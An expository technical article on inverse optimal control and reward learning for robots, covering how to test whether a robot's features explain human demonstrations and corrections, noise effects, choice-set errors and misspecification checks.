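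Suppose a person is choosing where on a table to put a cup, and the robot's two features are half the squared distance to (0, 0) and half the squared distance to (4, 0). At a point (p, q), the gradients are (p, q) and (p − 4, q), so their weighted sum is (p − 4θ₂, q). This is zero only if q = 0 and p = 4θ₂, so the points that are optimal under some weighting form the line segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0). If the person puts the cup at (1, 0), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 explain her choice. If she puts it at (2, 1), the second component of the sum is 1 whatever the weights, so no weighting explains that choice.

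With more features, a computer can do the same check. The demonstration fixes the gradients, so only the weights are unknown. Finding weights that make the weighted gradients cancel is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. If the features are also convex, meaning bowl-shaped, any point where the weighted gradients cancel is the lowest point of the weighted sum. Solving the program then either finds weights that make the demonstration exactly optimal or proves that there are none.

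Constraints add terms to the sum. Suppose a tray covers the near part of the table, so the cup can't go anywhere with q below 1. The person may have put it at (2, 1) because that was as close to the segment as she could get. With equal weights, the features' gradients add up to (0, 1), and the constraint at the tray's edge can add the (0, −1) needed to bring the sum to zero. A constraint can contribute only where the behaviour is up against it, and only in one direction. Engineers call the full set of requirements the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Each constraint adds one unknown, but the problem is still a linear program, and solving it still determines whether any weighting fits the demonstration if the constraints are convex.

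The test is harder to pass with several demonstrations because one set of weights must fit them all. For example, the point (1, 0) is optimal only with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and (3, 0) only with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so no single weighting fits both.

### Why real demonstrations almost never pass

If a robot records seven joint angles at 100 moments, a demonstration is a list of 700 numbers. When three feature weights must add up to 1, only two can be chosen freely, so the optimal paths typically form a two-dimensional surface in a 700-dimensional space. Even a slight tremor moves a demonstration off that surface. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, write that real trajectories are "never truly optimal" because of noise and measurement error. If the robot required an exact fit, it would therefore reject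 every list of features, including the right one.

Noise can also hide a constraint, as *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) points out. If the sensor records the cup beside the tray at (2, 1.05), the cup no longer seems to touch the tray's edge. The edge then can't contribute to the sum, so an optimal choice fails the test.

Researchers therefore use two measures of how close a demonstration comes to passing. The residual is the length of the sum of the weighted gradients, under the weights that make that length smallest. The other is the distance from the demonstration to the nearest behaviour that is exactly optimal under some weighting. For the cup at (2, 1), the sum is (0, 1) and the nearest point on the segment is (2, 0), so both measures are 1.

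The two measures agree here only because the features have convenient units. If the designer multiplies both features by 100, the residual becomes 100 and the distance stays at 1. Keshavarz and colleagues say that a model with very large residuals can't be good, but what counts as "very large" depends on the features' units.

Minimising the residual can also give the wrong weights. Suppose only the first feature is made nine times as steep, and the person puts the cup at (2, 2). The nearest optimal point is (2, 0), which is optimal under weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The residual is 3.6 under these weights but only 2.8 under weights of about 0.01 and 0.99, which give the steep feature almost no weight. A method that minimises the residual therefore selects the second pair, and a robot using those weights would put the cup at (3.6, 0).

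### Trapping the distance between two bounds

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose judging a list of features by the distance. For a demonstration y, they want

p* = the smallest |y − x|² over every x that is optimal under some weighting

The paper calls this a projection onto the set of optimal behaviours. It is much harder than the linear program because x is now unknown too, and the equations multiply it by the unknown weights. Calculating p* exactly is usually impractical, so the paper gives an upper and a lower bound instead.

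The upper bound comes from a search. The computer picks some weights, works out the best behaviour under them, measures its distance from the demonstration, and adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. Every behaviour it finds is optimal under some weighting, so p* can't be larger than the smallest squared distance found. But the search may stop before it finds the best weights, so a large upper bound may only reflect a poor search.

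To get the lower bound, the researchers relax the problem by replacing each product of a weight and a coordinate with a new unknown. If the weight is 0.5 and the coordinate is 2, the product should be 1, but the relaxed problem may allow 1.2. The new unknowns have to satisfy only some of the conditions that real products always meet. The main one is a matrix inequality, which requires the table of all the products to be positive semidefinite. The relaxed problem includes every solution to the original problem and some impossible ones, so its smallest squared distance can't be larger than p*.

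Only a large lower bound can reject the features. Suppose a designer will accept a squared distance of up to 1:

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | No weighting comes close enough |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | At least one weighting comes close enough |
| 0.1 | 5 | Undecided |

In the undecided case, the features may be inadequate, the search may have missed a good weighting, or the relaxation may have been too loose.

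Bečanović and colleagues tried this on small artificial problems. In one, the behaviour was a point in a plane and there were five quadratic features. The researchers took a point outside the set of optimal points, made 100 noisy copies of it, and compared the average distances that different methods gave:

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 3.78 |
| True distance, from an exhaustive search | 4.09 |
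| Local search | 4.09 |
| Optimal point under the weights with the smallest residual | 6.98 |

A designer with a tolerance of 3 could reject these features using the lower bound alone. With a tolerance of 5, the features are acceptable, but a designer relying on the residual method would have rejected them. The researchers recommend running the residual method first because it is fast, then calculating the lower bound if the residual isn't almost zero. The local search did very well here, but searching over five weights in a plane is among the easiest problems of this kind.

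### A perfect fit may mean very little

A designer who sees the cup at (2, 1) could add a third feature, half the squared distance to (2, 3). The optimal points then fill the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3). The cup is inside this triangle, and weights of one third each make its position optimal. The squared distance from the cup to the nearest optimal point drops from 1 to 0, but nothing shows that the person cares about (2, 3).

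Many other features would have worked just as well. One centred at (0, 2) also gives a perfect fit, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. But the two explanations lead to different predictions if the object at (4, 0) moves to (10, 0) and its feature moves with it. The first puts the cup at (4, 1) and the second puts it at (5, 1), so a second demonstration after the move could rule out at least one of them. A designer could even make any single demonstration fit perfectly by adding a feature for the distance from the demonstration itself.

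The laptop feature that Bobu and colleagues gave their robot arm has a similar weakness. If all the weight is on that feature, every path that stays outside its fixed radius has a cost of zero, the lowest possible. A path that curves around someone's body therefore passes the exact test as long as it stays outside that radius.

Keshavarz and colleagues avoid trivial fits like this by fixing the weight on a part of the objective already known to matter. For the arm, a designer could require some weight on efficiency. The table and laptop features would then have to account for the difference between the person's path and the most efficient one.

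### How noise affects the two measures

For years, researchers often preferred the residual because it is quick to calculate. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) argues that the residual isn't reliable enough for human movement, and notes that researchers who used it rarely checked whether the learned weights would reproduce the recorded motion. The paper cites *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, 2022), which found that errors of only 0.1 degrees in the joint angles can produce large errors in both the weights and the reconstructed motion.

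Part of the reason is probably that many features depend on speed or acceleration, and calculating these from recorded positions magnifies small errors. Suppose a sensor records a joint's angle 100 times a second with a typical error of 0.1 degrees. Speed calculated from neighbouring readings then has a typical error of about 14 degrees per second, and acceleration about 2,400 degrees per second squared. These errors carry over into the gradients, so the residual can be large even if the features are right.

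The 2024 study keeps the accuracy of the distance measure but makes the search faster. The usual search, called bilevel, solves the whole planning problem again for every set of weights. The single-level version searches for the weights and the path together, requiring the path to satisfy the optimality conditions while keeping it close to the recording. A residual method instead keeps the recorded path and allows it to violate the conditions.

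The researchers simulated a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, with five features such as joint speed, torque and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They added 0.1 to 10 degrees of noise to each joint. The single-level method averaged 0.549 seconds, compared with 8.240 for the bilevel method. The single-level method's error in reconstructing the true path grew roughly in proportion to the noise. In the run with the median error, the reconstructed path was off by 2.37 degrees.

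At some noise levels, the method recovered the path well but got the weights wrong, which is another case of non-identifiability. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet think this happened because some features, such as joint speed and jerk, are correlated, so changing their weights hardly affects the best path. The study couldn't test for missing features, because the simulated arm's objective used only the five features on the list.

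Other simulations also favour methods that allow for noise. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (2020) found that likelihood-based methods handled noisy data better than a residual method, although the residual method was fast. Even without noise, a residual can mislead if the recording is incomplete. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) shows that the recovered weights can depend heavily on where the recording starts. A person's actions depend partly on what she plans to do later, which the recording may not include.

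The residual does better with perfect recordings. In some of their simulations, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, added an unknown term to the true cost, which is much like leaving out a feature. Their residual method learned the true cost better than three older methods when the added term was small, and about as well when it was large. So the main problem with residuals is that noise and missing features both increase them, and we can't tell from a single number which was responsible.

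### Choosing a threshold

Distance is useful because designers can compare it with known measurement errors. Suppose the person aimed for (2, 0) but the cup ended up at (2, 1). If her typical error in each direction is 0.5, she will miss the segment by at least 1 about 5% of the time, so one such miss is weak evidence against the features. If her typical error is 0.2, she will miss by that much less than once in a million attempts.

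The threshold also has to account for the length of the recording. With 700 joint angles, three features and independent errors of about 0.5 degrees, the squared distance will be about 175 even if the features are right. Dividing by 700 and taking the square root gives 0.5 degrees again, which is easier to judge. The threshold may need to allow for larger errors in human movement, since Bečanović, Miller and colleagues mention that measurements of hip angles during walking can be wrong by several degrees. A designer who allows for errors that large could overlook a missing feature that affects the motion only slightly.

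The distance doesn't measure how much the mismatch matters to the person. Five degrees at the shoulder usually moves a cup much farther than five degrees at the wrist, but both add the same amount to a distance measured in joint angles. A wrong list of features can still be useful. Keshavarz and colleagues simulated shoppers whose preferences followed a square-root formula, then fitted a quadratic one. No quadratic could match the original exactly, but the fitted one predicted demand at new prices with a relative error of 6%.

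### Robot arms are harder than points on a table

The exact test is conclusive only for convex problems, and keeping away from an object usually isn't a convex problem. For example, a feature that measures closeness to a laptop peaks at the laptop's centre, where its gradient is zero. If a robot arm's straight path crosses that centre, moving the path slightly to either side would make it safer, but the test doesn't detect this because it checks only the gradient. The path can therefore pass even though it crosses the laptop at the worst possible place.

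Even in a non-convex problem, the best path must satisfy the optimality conditions, provided the features are smooth and the constraints are well behaved. If an exact recording of a demonstration fails these conditions under every weighting of the features, no weighting makes it the best path. But no recording is exact, so designers still need to measure how far a recording is from satisfying the conditions.

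The upper bound on that distance becomes less secure because a single-level search may return a path that satisfies the conditions but isn't the best one, and the distance to such a path doesn't limit the distance to an optimal one. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet saw no such cases in their simulations but accept that they could occur in more complex ones. A planner can also get stuck at a local minimum. In a simulation in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025), one existing method put too much weight on avoiding obstacles. When the planner used those weights, every path that started behind the obstacles got stuck this way and never reached the goal.

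Lower bounds take more computation as problems grow. The matrix has one row for each number in the behaviour, one for each weight, and one more. For a point in a plane and five features, it has 8 rows and 36 distinct entries. For the 700-number path and three features, it has 704 rows and about 248,000 distinct entries. Giving every angle an upper and a lower limit adds 1,400 rows and brings the total to about 2.2 million distinct entries. A designer could describe the path with fewer numbers, but this would smooth away some of what the person did.

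Bečanović, Miller and colleagues implemented their bounds only for quadratic features and linear constraints, and left real human data for later work. For more general polynomial features, they describe a series of increasingly tight lower bounds, but the size of the calculation grows very quickly. In *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014) had earlier proposed a method with strong theoretical guarantees for nonlinear problems and illustrated it on academic examples.

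Dahmani and colleagues took recordings of one person reaching for a bar from five starting postures and tried to explain each with seven features, including joint speed, torque and distance to the bar. Their new search usually reconstructed the joint angles to within about 4 degrees, but the error for the fifth posture was 8.7 degrees. The older bilevel search had an error of 19.9 degrees on the same motion with the same features. A researcher who had run only the older search would have blamed the features for an error that was largely due to the search.

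Dahmani and colleagues think the remaining error probably comes from the choice of features. They may be right, but an even better search might reduce it further. Proving that the features were inadequate would require a lower bound on the error that exceeds the expected measurement error. The 2022 method can't provide one here, because the arm's equations of motion aren't linear.

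## Can a person's corrections prove that the features are insufficient?

Testing a demonstration means finding the best path under every weighting, which is hard to do for a robot arm. Corrections allow a simpler argument because each one rules out some weightings. If a person's corrections together rule out all of them, at least one of the robot's assumptions must be false.

Suppose a robot has one weight to learn, between 0 and 1, for how strongly it should avoid a laptop. One correction makes sense only if the weight is above 0.6, and a later one only if it is below 0.4, so no weight fits both. The person may have been protecting something the robot has no feature for, such as her face. But she may also have pushed the wrong way by accident or changed her mind. The contradiction proves that the robot's features and its assumptions about her corrections can't all be right, but it doesn't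 show which is wrong.

Corrections that agree with each other prove even less. If they only require the weight to be between 0.2 and 0.8, the features may be sufficient, or a feature may be missing that has not mattered yet.

### How a correction cuts the range of weights

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, built this argument into a learning method that can report its own failure. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The robot already knows the cost J of its task, such as its distance from a target. It has to learn a safety constraint, a weighted sum of features that must stay below zero:

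g(x) = Φ₀(x) + θ₁Φ₁(x) + ... + θᵣΦᵣ(x) < 0

The amount by which g is below zero is the safety margin. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest combined cost,

J(x) − γ log(−g(x))

where γ sets how cautious it is. The second term grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero, which keeps the plan inside the boundary.

As in the quadcopter experiment by Jin and colleagues, a correction gives only a direction, such as "left". The researchers assume that moving that way would lower the combined cost under the weights the person has in mind. Close to the boundary, the safety term dominates, so a correction there should point towards safety even if it slows the task down.

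For example, suppose a drone's constraint is −1 + θΦ < 0, its current plan has Φ = 1, and θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The safety margin is then 1 − θ. The person presses "down", which raises the task cost at a rate of 2 and lowers the feature at a rate of 4. With γ = 0.5, the combined cost changes at a rate of

2 − 0.5 × 4θ/(1 − θ)

This is zero or negative only if θ is at least 0.5, so the robot discards every weight below 0.5. The researchers also assume that people intervene while the plan is still safe by their own standards, which here requires θ to be below 1. With more weights, each correction still gives two linear inequalities, and each inequality removes the remaining weights on one side of a flat boundary.

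The cut fell at 0.5 because that was the drone's current weight. Under the current weights the plan is already the best available, so a small change in any direction makes almost no difference to its cost. The cut therefore always passes through the current weights. If those weights are near the edge of the region, a correction might remove only a sliver. To avoid this, the robot fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside the region and uses its centre as the next weights. Each correction then removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, where r is the number of weights. That is half with two weights and 5% with 20.

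### When the method reports misspecification

The robot starts with a box that contains every weighting it will consider. Xie and colleagues' guarantee depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A set of weights with non-zero volume is acceptable to the person | A feature is missing, or only one exact weighting will do |
| Those weights lie inside the starting box | The designer set the limits too narrowly |
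| On average, corrections lower the combined cost under all of those weights | She presses the wrong key |
| The plan is still safe by her standards when she corrects it | She reacts too late |
| Her wishes may vary, but only within the acceptable set | She changes her mind about what is safe |
| The robot has the right task cost and model of its own motion, and finds the best plan, at least locally | The planner gets stuck |

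If they all hold, no correction ever removes an acceptable weighting. Suppose the acceptable set contains a ball of radius ρ. The region must always have room for that ball, but it shrinks with every correction, so the person must be satisfied within

K = log(volume of ball / volume of box) / log(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the box had an area of 64 and ρ was 0.02, which gives K = 16. (The researchers report 17.28, but their calculation leaves out the π in the area of a circle.) Over 50 runs the method needed about 12 corrections on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240. A simulated two-jointed arm with five weights needed 25 to 30, although the formula allows 69.

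A second theorem covers misspecification in which acceptable weights exist but all lie outside the box. Every cut keeps the side containing the acceptable weights, so the remaining region closes in on them until it reaches the edge of the box, where its volume shrinks towards zero. The robot therefore checks its weights after K − 1 corrections and reports misspecification if any of them is very close to its upper or lower limit. The researchers tested this on the pendulum by limiting both weights to between −1 and 0.8, when the true weights were 0.6 and 1. The estimate moved towards the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

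The pendulum had both features it needed, though, and only the limits were wrong. The theorem is also restricted to this kind of case, because its proof assumes that acceptable weights exist outside the box. If a feature is missing, there may be no acceptable weights at all.

In the example with one weight, suppose the robot alternates between two situations, and the person wants a weight above 0.6 in the first and below 0.4 in the second. The weight starts at 0.5, and she corrects it upwards. It moves to 0.75, and she corrects it downwards. Each cut goes through the current weight, so some range always remains and the robot never reaches an outright contradiction. The weight settles near 0.58, which is wrong in both situations. Because 0.58 is not close to 0 or 1, the check doesn't detect a problem, and the algorithm returns 0.58.

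The first theorem provides a broader test. If the person is still correcting the robot after K corrections, at least one of the assumptions is false, wherever the weights have ended up. A robot that reported all such cases would catch a missing feature that repeatedly led to corrections. Weights at the edge of the box would suggest that the limits are too narrow, and weights in the middle would suggest a missing feature or mistaken corrections. But the test depends on ρ, which the designer has to guess. If the acceptable set is smaller than the guess, the robot may raise a false alarm.

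### Tests with people

Fifteen students at Arizona State University used this method to teach robots in two simulated games. In one, they used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate whose position the drone wasn't given. In the other, a robot arm had to fit its gripper through a narrow slot. Both games used 20 features, each a smooth bump centred on a different position or angle. The students then taught a real Franka arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They corrected the arm by hand, and the robot used the direction of each correction.

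| Task | Trials per person | Corrections allowed | Success rate | Average corrections when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 10 | 25 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm and slot | 10 | 25 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring | 5 | 15 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

To succeed, the drone had to reach its targets six times in a row without a collision, and the real arm had to get more than 50 grams of water into the sink. The results are good for beginners who could give only directions.

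The researchers did not test the misspecification check with people. With 20 weights, K is at least 342 corrections for both games, even if the acceptable set contains the largest ball that fits in the box, and all the trials ended long before that. After 25 corrections, the theory guarantees only that the robot has ruled out about 72% of the box. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to teach a constraint that the features couldn't express.

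A successful trial doesn't prove the robot has learned the whole constraint either. The drone's targets were all higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the gate's top edge. The average learned boundary matched that edge and missed the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect the drone would fail if a target were below the gate. The features covered that area, but the corrections contained too little information about it.

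### What one mistaken correction does

Suppose the acceptable weights are between 0.3 and 0.4, but the person accidentally signals that 0.5 is too low. The robot permanently discards everything below 0.5, so good corrections afterwards can only bring the weight down towards 0.5. The edge check doesn't detect the error because 0.5 is in the middle of the original range. If she keeps making the same mistake, the weight climbs towards 1 and the robot reports misspecification, even though its features and limits were fine.

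Xie and colleagues found that wrong corrections were the main cause of failure in their user studies. In one failed drone trial, a participant wrongly pressed "up" at the start and never managed to fix the mistake. They suggested loosening each cut slightly or screening out likely mistakes, but left both for future work.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that does tolerate mistakes. Robots learn from batches of choices between pairs of motions. If a batch has ten choices and the designer allows for two mistakes, the robot keeps every objective that agrees with at least eight of the choices. The researchers prove that the robot keeps the true objective as long as no batch contains more mistakes than the designer allowed.

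They tested the method with a program that answered according to a known reward, and reversed some of its answers. In a simulated walking task, the true reward led to a score of 473. With 30% of the answers reversed, the new method scored 417 and a standard one scored 277. With none reversed, the new method scored 459 and the standard one scored 444. No people took part in the test. The proof assumes that the true objective is among those the robot can consider.

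The same idea could make a proof of misspecification more reliable, but it would also make some missing features harder to detect. Suppose five of ten corrections require a weight above 0.6 and the other five require one below 0.4. No weight agrees with more than five corrections, so even a robot that allows for two mistakes finds no acceptable weight. It can conclude that its features are insufficient or that more than two of the corrections were wrong. But if nine corrections concern the laptop and one concerns the person's face, the robot can dismiss that one as a mistake, so it can't tell a missing feature that rarely matters from an occasional mistake.

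Other methods change how much the robot learns from each correction. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) reports a simulation in which the robot still learned when researchers added random noise to a teacher's feedback, but it needed more corrections. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes weighting corrections by confidence as a response to misleading corrections. This weighting reduces the harm from misleading corrections but doesn't rule anything out.

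*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to adjust the robot's learning rule before the robot meets anyone. The training uses noisy or biased corrections from simulated people and rewards updates that bring the robot's weights closer to the true ones. The paper reports more accurate weights and less regret than existing methods in simulations and a user study. The designer has to supply a model of how people make mistakes, a guess about which weights are likely, or both. The simulated people always want something the robot's weights can express, so when a real person wants something else, the adjusted rule may treat their correction as a clumsy attempt to convey one of the likely weightings.

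### Does an order make sense under any weights?

A person can tell a robot what to do instead of pushing it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and can either obey it or take the action favoured by its estimate of the person's preferences. If the robot has the right features and model of how people choose, using the estimate is at least as good on average as always obeying, because the person sometimes gives a bad order. The researchers then gave the robot the wrong features.

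In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot chose among ten actions and the person cared about ten features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the right list, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, because it mistook good orders for bad ones when the reasons for them involved features it lacked. It could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that it is much safer to include too many features than too few.

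They also propose a way for the robot to notice the problem. Suppose three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting makes the middle action the best, because it always scores zero, and whenever one outer action scores below zero, the other scores above zero. If the person orders the middle action, she has made a mistake or cares about something the features leave out.

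Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using maximum likelihood will obey the first order it receives if any weighting of the features makes that order the best choice. The check relies on this result. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, but for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of them, it concludes that it is probably missing features and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

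The check works only if there are few features compared with the number of actions. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can ever be best, so a person who cares about something else will soon order an action that no weighting makes best. With ten actions and nine or more features, each action is the best under some weighting, unless its feature values are exactly a weighted average of the other actions' values. The robot would then pass the check even if it lacked a dozen features that the person cared about. Following the advice to include extra features therefore makes this check less useful.

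The check also considers each order separately, so it would pass both an order that requires a weight above 0.6 and another that requires the same weight to be below 0.4, even though no weight satisfies both. The simulated people chose only from a list of ten actions, so the results don't show how the check would work with people who push a robot arm. A robot can easily fall back on obeying an order that specifies a complete action, but a push doesn't specify the rest of the path.

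## What else can make good features look bad, or bad features look good?

A woman guides a robot arm from a shelf to a table, and the cup swings wide to the left. No weighting of the robot's features explains the path well, so β is low. The robot may lack a feature for something she was avoiding. But the arm may also have drifted as she pushed it, she may have found a straighter path too hard, or she may have swerved around a cat that the camera missed. Bobu and colleagues concede that their test can't distinguish missing features from a wrong model of how people choose. A designer who responds to every low β by adding a feature will add some unnecessary ones.

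### The robot has the wrong model of the person

The noisily rational model treats mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same mistake. Suppose the arm always coasts 10 cm to the left of where the woman means it to go. Her path then looks like a poor choice under every weighting, even if the robot has every feature she cares about. The drift can also make a wrong objective look right. If a laptop is on the right, the robot may conclude with high confidence that she is avoiding it.

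Watching her for longer doesn't settle the question. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results on this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that we can't infer both what people want and how they turn their wants into actions from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Someone who always passes close to the laptop may like being near it, or may be trying to avoid it and failing every time. Preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to identify the right one. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions are continuous, as a robot arm's are, a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a huge error in the inferred weights.

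A designer can check for drift by using a task whose objective is already known. For example, the designer could tape a line to the table and ask the woman to move the cup along it. If the cup again ends up 10 cm to the left, the designer should make the robot allow for the drift before changing its features. If she follows the line accurately, a missing feature becomes more likely.

Schwarzer and colleagues list several studies that used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's β or their beliefs about how a machine will move. Their own method skips the model of the person and trains a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. It works only if people behave the same way during training as they do later. The taped line has the same limitation, because someone who concentrates hard on a line may be less careful with a cup of coffee.

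### The robot misjudges what the person could have done

To interpret a choice, the robot has to assume which options the person was choosing from, known as the choice set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

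The choice set directly affects β. In the earlier example with paths costing 1, 2 and 3, the lowest β fits best when a person demonstrates the path that costs 2. But if her joystick can't produce the path that costs 1, she took the better of two, and the highest β fits best, even though the features and the demonstration are the same. This could have affected the β fitted to the demonstrations that Bobu and colleagues collected, because each of their 1,500 alternatives was the best path for some weighting, and a beginner guiding an arm with seven joints may not be able to produce paths that good.

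Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in her choice set, and the robot used it to learn how much she minded lava and each extra step. The researchers sorted the errors into five classes and ran 24 trials of each. They measured regret against what the robot would have achieved with the right choice set, so regret was negative when a wrong set helped.

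| Robot's choice set compared with the person's | Was the best option available to her? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. The high average in the last row came from a few cases of very high regret, the worst at 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose both of the paths she can think of cross a lot of lava, and she picks the slightly better one. If every other path in the robot's set is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot infers that she prefers long paths that cross lava.

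Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large choice set, which makes that worst class less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. They describe a joystick user who can't help spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes she could have spilled none infers that she wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for people who always choose their best available option, a set that is too large can make the robot certain of the wrong objective, while one that is too small can, at worst, teach it nothing.

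One robot compares each demonstration only with noisier versions of it and with similar paths that need fewer or steadier joystick commands. In a study with ten students, it learned more accurate feature weights than a robot that assumed people could produce any path.

The two papers also disagree about confidence. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a choice set that was too small tended to make the robot overconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the robot too cautious. Their proof assumes that the person chooses perfectly. If choices are noisy, the effect depends on which options the set leaves out. Suppose β = 1 and the robot is deciding between two equally likely weightings. The chosen path has a cost of 0 under the first and 1 under the second, and the rejected path has the opposite costs. The robot then gives the first weighting a probability of 73%. Including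 another path like the chosen one would lower this to 67%, so leaving it out makes the robot overconfident. Including another like the rejected one would raise it to 79%, so leaving that out makes the robot too cautious.

A small choice set can also hide missing features. If the alternatives are mostly shakier versions of what the woman did, her wide path to the left will look smooth and efficient by comparison, and β will be high even though none of the robot's features explain why she went left.

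The robot could check its choice set by performing the path it rates higher and asking the person whether she prefers it to her own. She can now choose either path, even one that would have been hard to demonstrate. If she prefers the robot's path, the robot had probably overestimated what she could do or had thought of. If she still prefers her own, the robot has the wrong weights or lacks a feature.

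### The person saw something that the data omit

A designer can add a missing feature by writing a formula for it, but only if the robot's data contain the information the formula needs. For example, a formula that depends on the cat's position won't work if the camera never recorded the cat.

Repeated trips can reveal this problem. Suppose the cat is there half the time, so the woman sometimes goes left and sometimes goes straight, in rooms that look identical to the robot. Any feature computed from the recordings has the same values in both rooms, so no weighting can rank the left path higher in one and the straight path higher in the other. If she were only keeping the cup away from her body, she would go left every time.

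The method that Benac and colleagues published in May 2026 measures such inconsistencies by the size of the adjustment that each history's reward needs. Each adjustment consists of small bumps centred on points in the data, and its size is the total height of those bumps, ignoring signs. The method counts each bump once per history, even if it affects many decisions.

The first test used simulated navigation. The expert followed instructions to go left or right at certain junctions, but the learner saw only the expert's position. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one instruction governed one junction, 1.1 when one instruction governed two, and 2.7 when each junction had its own instruction. The measure therefore increased with the amount of missing information, not with the number of decisions that information affected.

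They then hid information in two medical settings, a simulator of monthly chemotherapy decisions for a brain tumour and real intensive-care records of how doctors treated low blood pressure.

| Setting | What the learner saw | Actions matched before adjustment | Actions matched after adjustment | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
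| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Everything recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments again followed the amount of useful information the researchers had hidden. The improvement in matching is less impressive because the method fits each adjustment to the same actions used to measure the match.

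Even when using everything in the intensive-care records, the average adjustment was 5.63. Benac and colleagues note that doctors may use information the records lack, such as what they see at the bedside. But disagreement among doctors about treatment would also make the adjustments larger. Because the method assumes that the experts chose well, it can't distinguish hidden information from disagreement. In a home, the designer could compare repeated trips by the same person to remove differences between people, though that person might still change their mind between trips.

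### The demonstrations say too little about a feature

People who have several things to control at once may neglect some of them. The woman may care about the laptop but concentrate so hard on keeping the cup upright that she passes the laptop at a different distance each time. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, also from May 2026, models this by giving each feature its own β. In terms of cost, the model is

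P(x) is proportional to exp(−(β₁θ₁Φ₁(x) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(x) + ...))

Each β appears only multiplied by its weight, θ. If the laptop feature seems not to influence her paths, she may not care about it (θ near zero) or may not have attended to it (β near zero). Her demonstrations fit both explanations equally well.

A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then looks for features whose values vary widely across the demonstrations, using simulated demonstrators who either controlled or ignored each feature to judge what counts as wide. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When learning from these, it gives the named feature a high β and the others a low one. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

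In simulation, a robot arm carrying coffee started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of its four features. When the demonstrations neglected one feature, the arm learned the right objective faster with targeted requests than with requests about randomly chosen features. Targeted requests also worked better when the demonstrations neglected two features, but how much better depended on which two.

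Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current path first, or named the neglected feature. The researchers scored the paths it preferred afterward on a scale from 0 to 1. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average, while the other two approaches lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

That gain was small and depended heavily on the change in β. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, the ones people gave after hearing the feature's name lowered the score by 0.017. When they applied the β values for targeted demonstrations to all three approaches, the approaches no longer differed significantly. The researchers argue that these values are justified only if the robot has told the person what to attend to. They also chose the neglected feature themselves, so the robot always named the right one.

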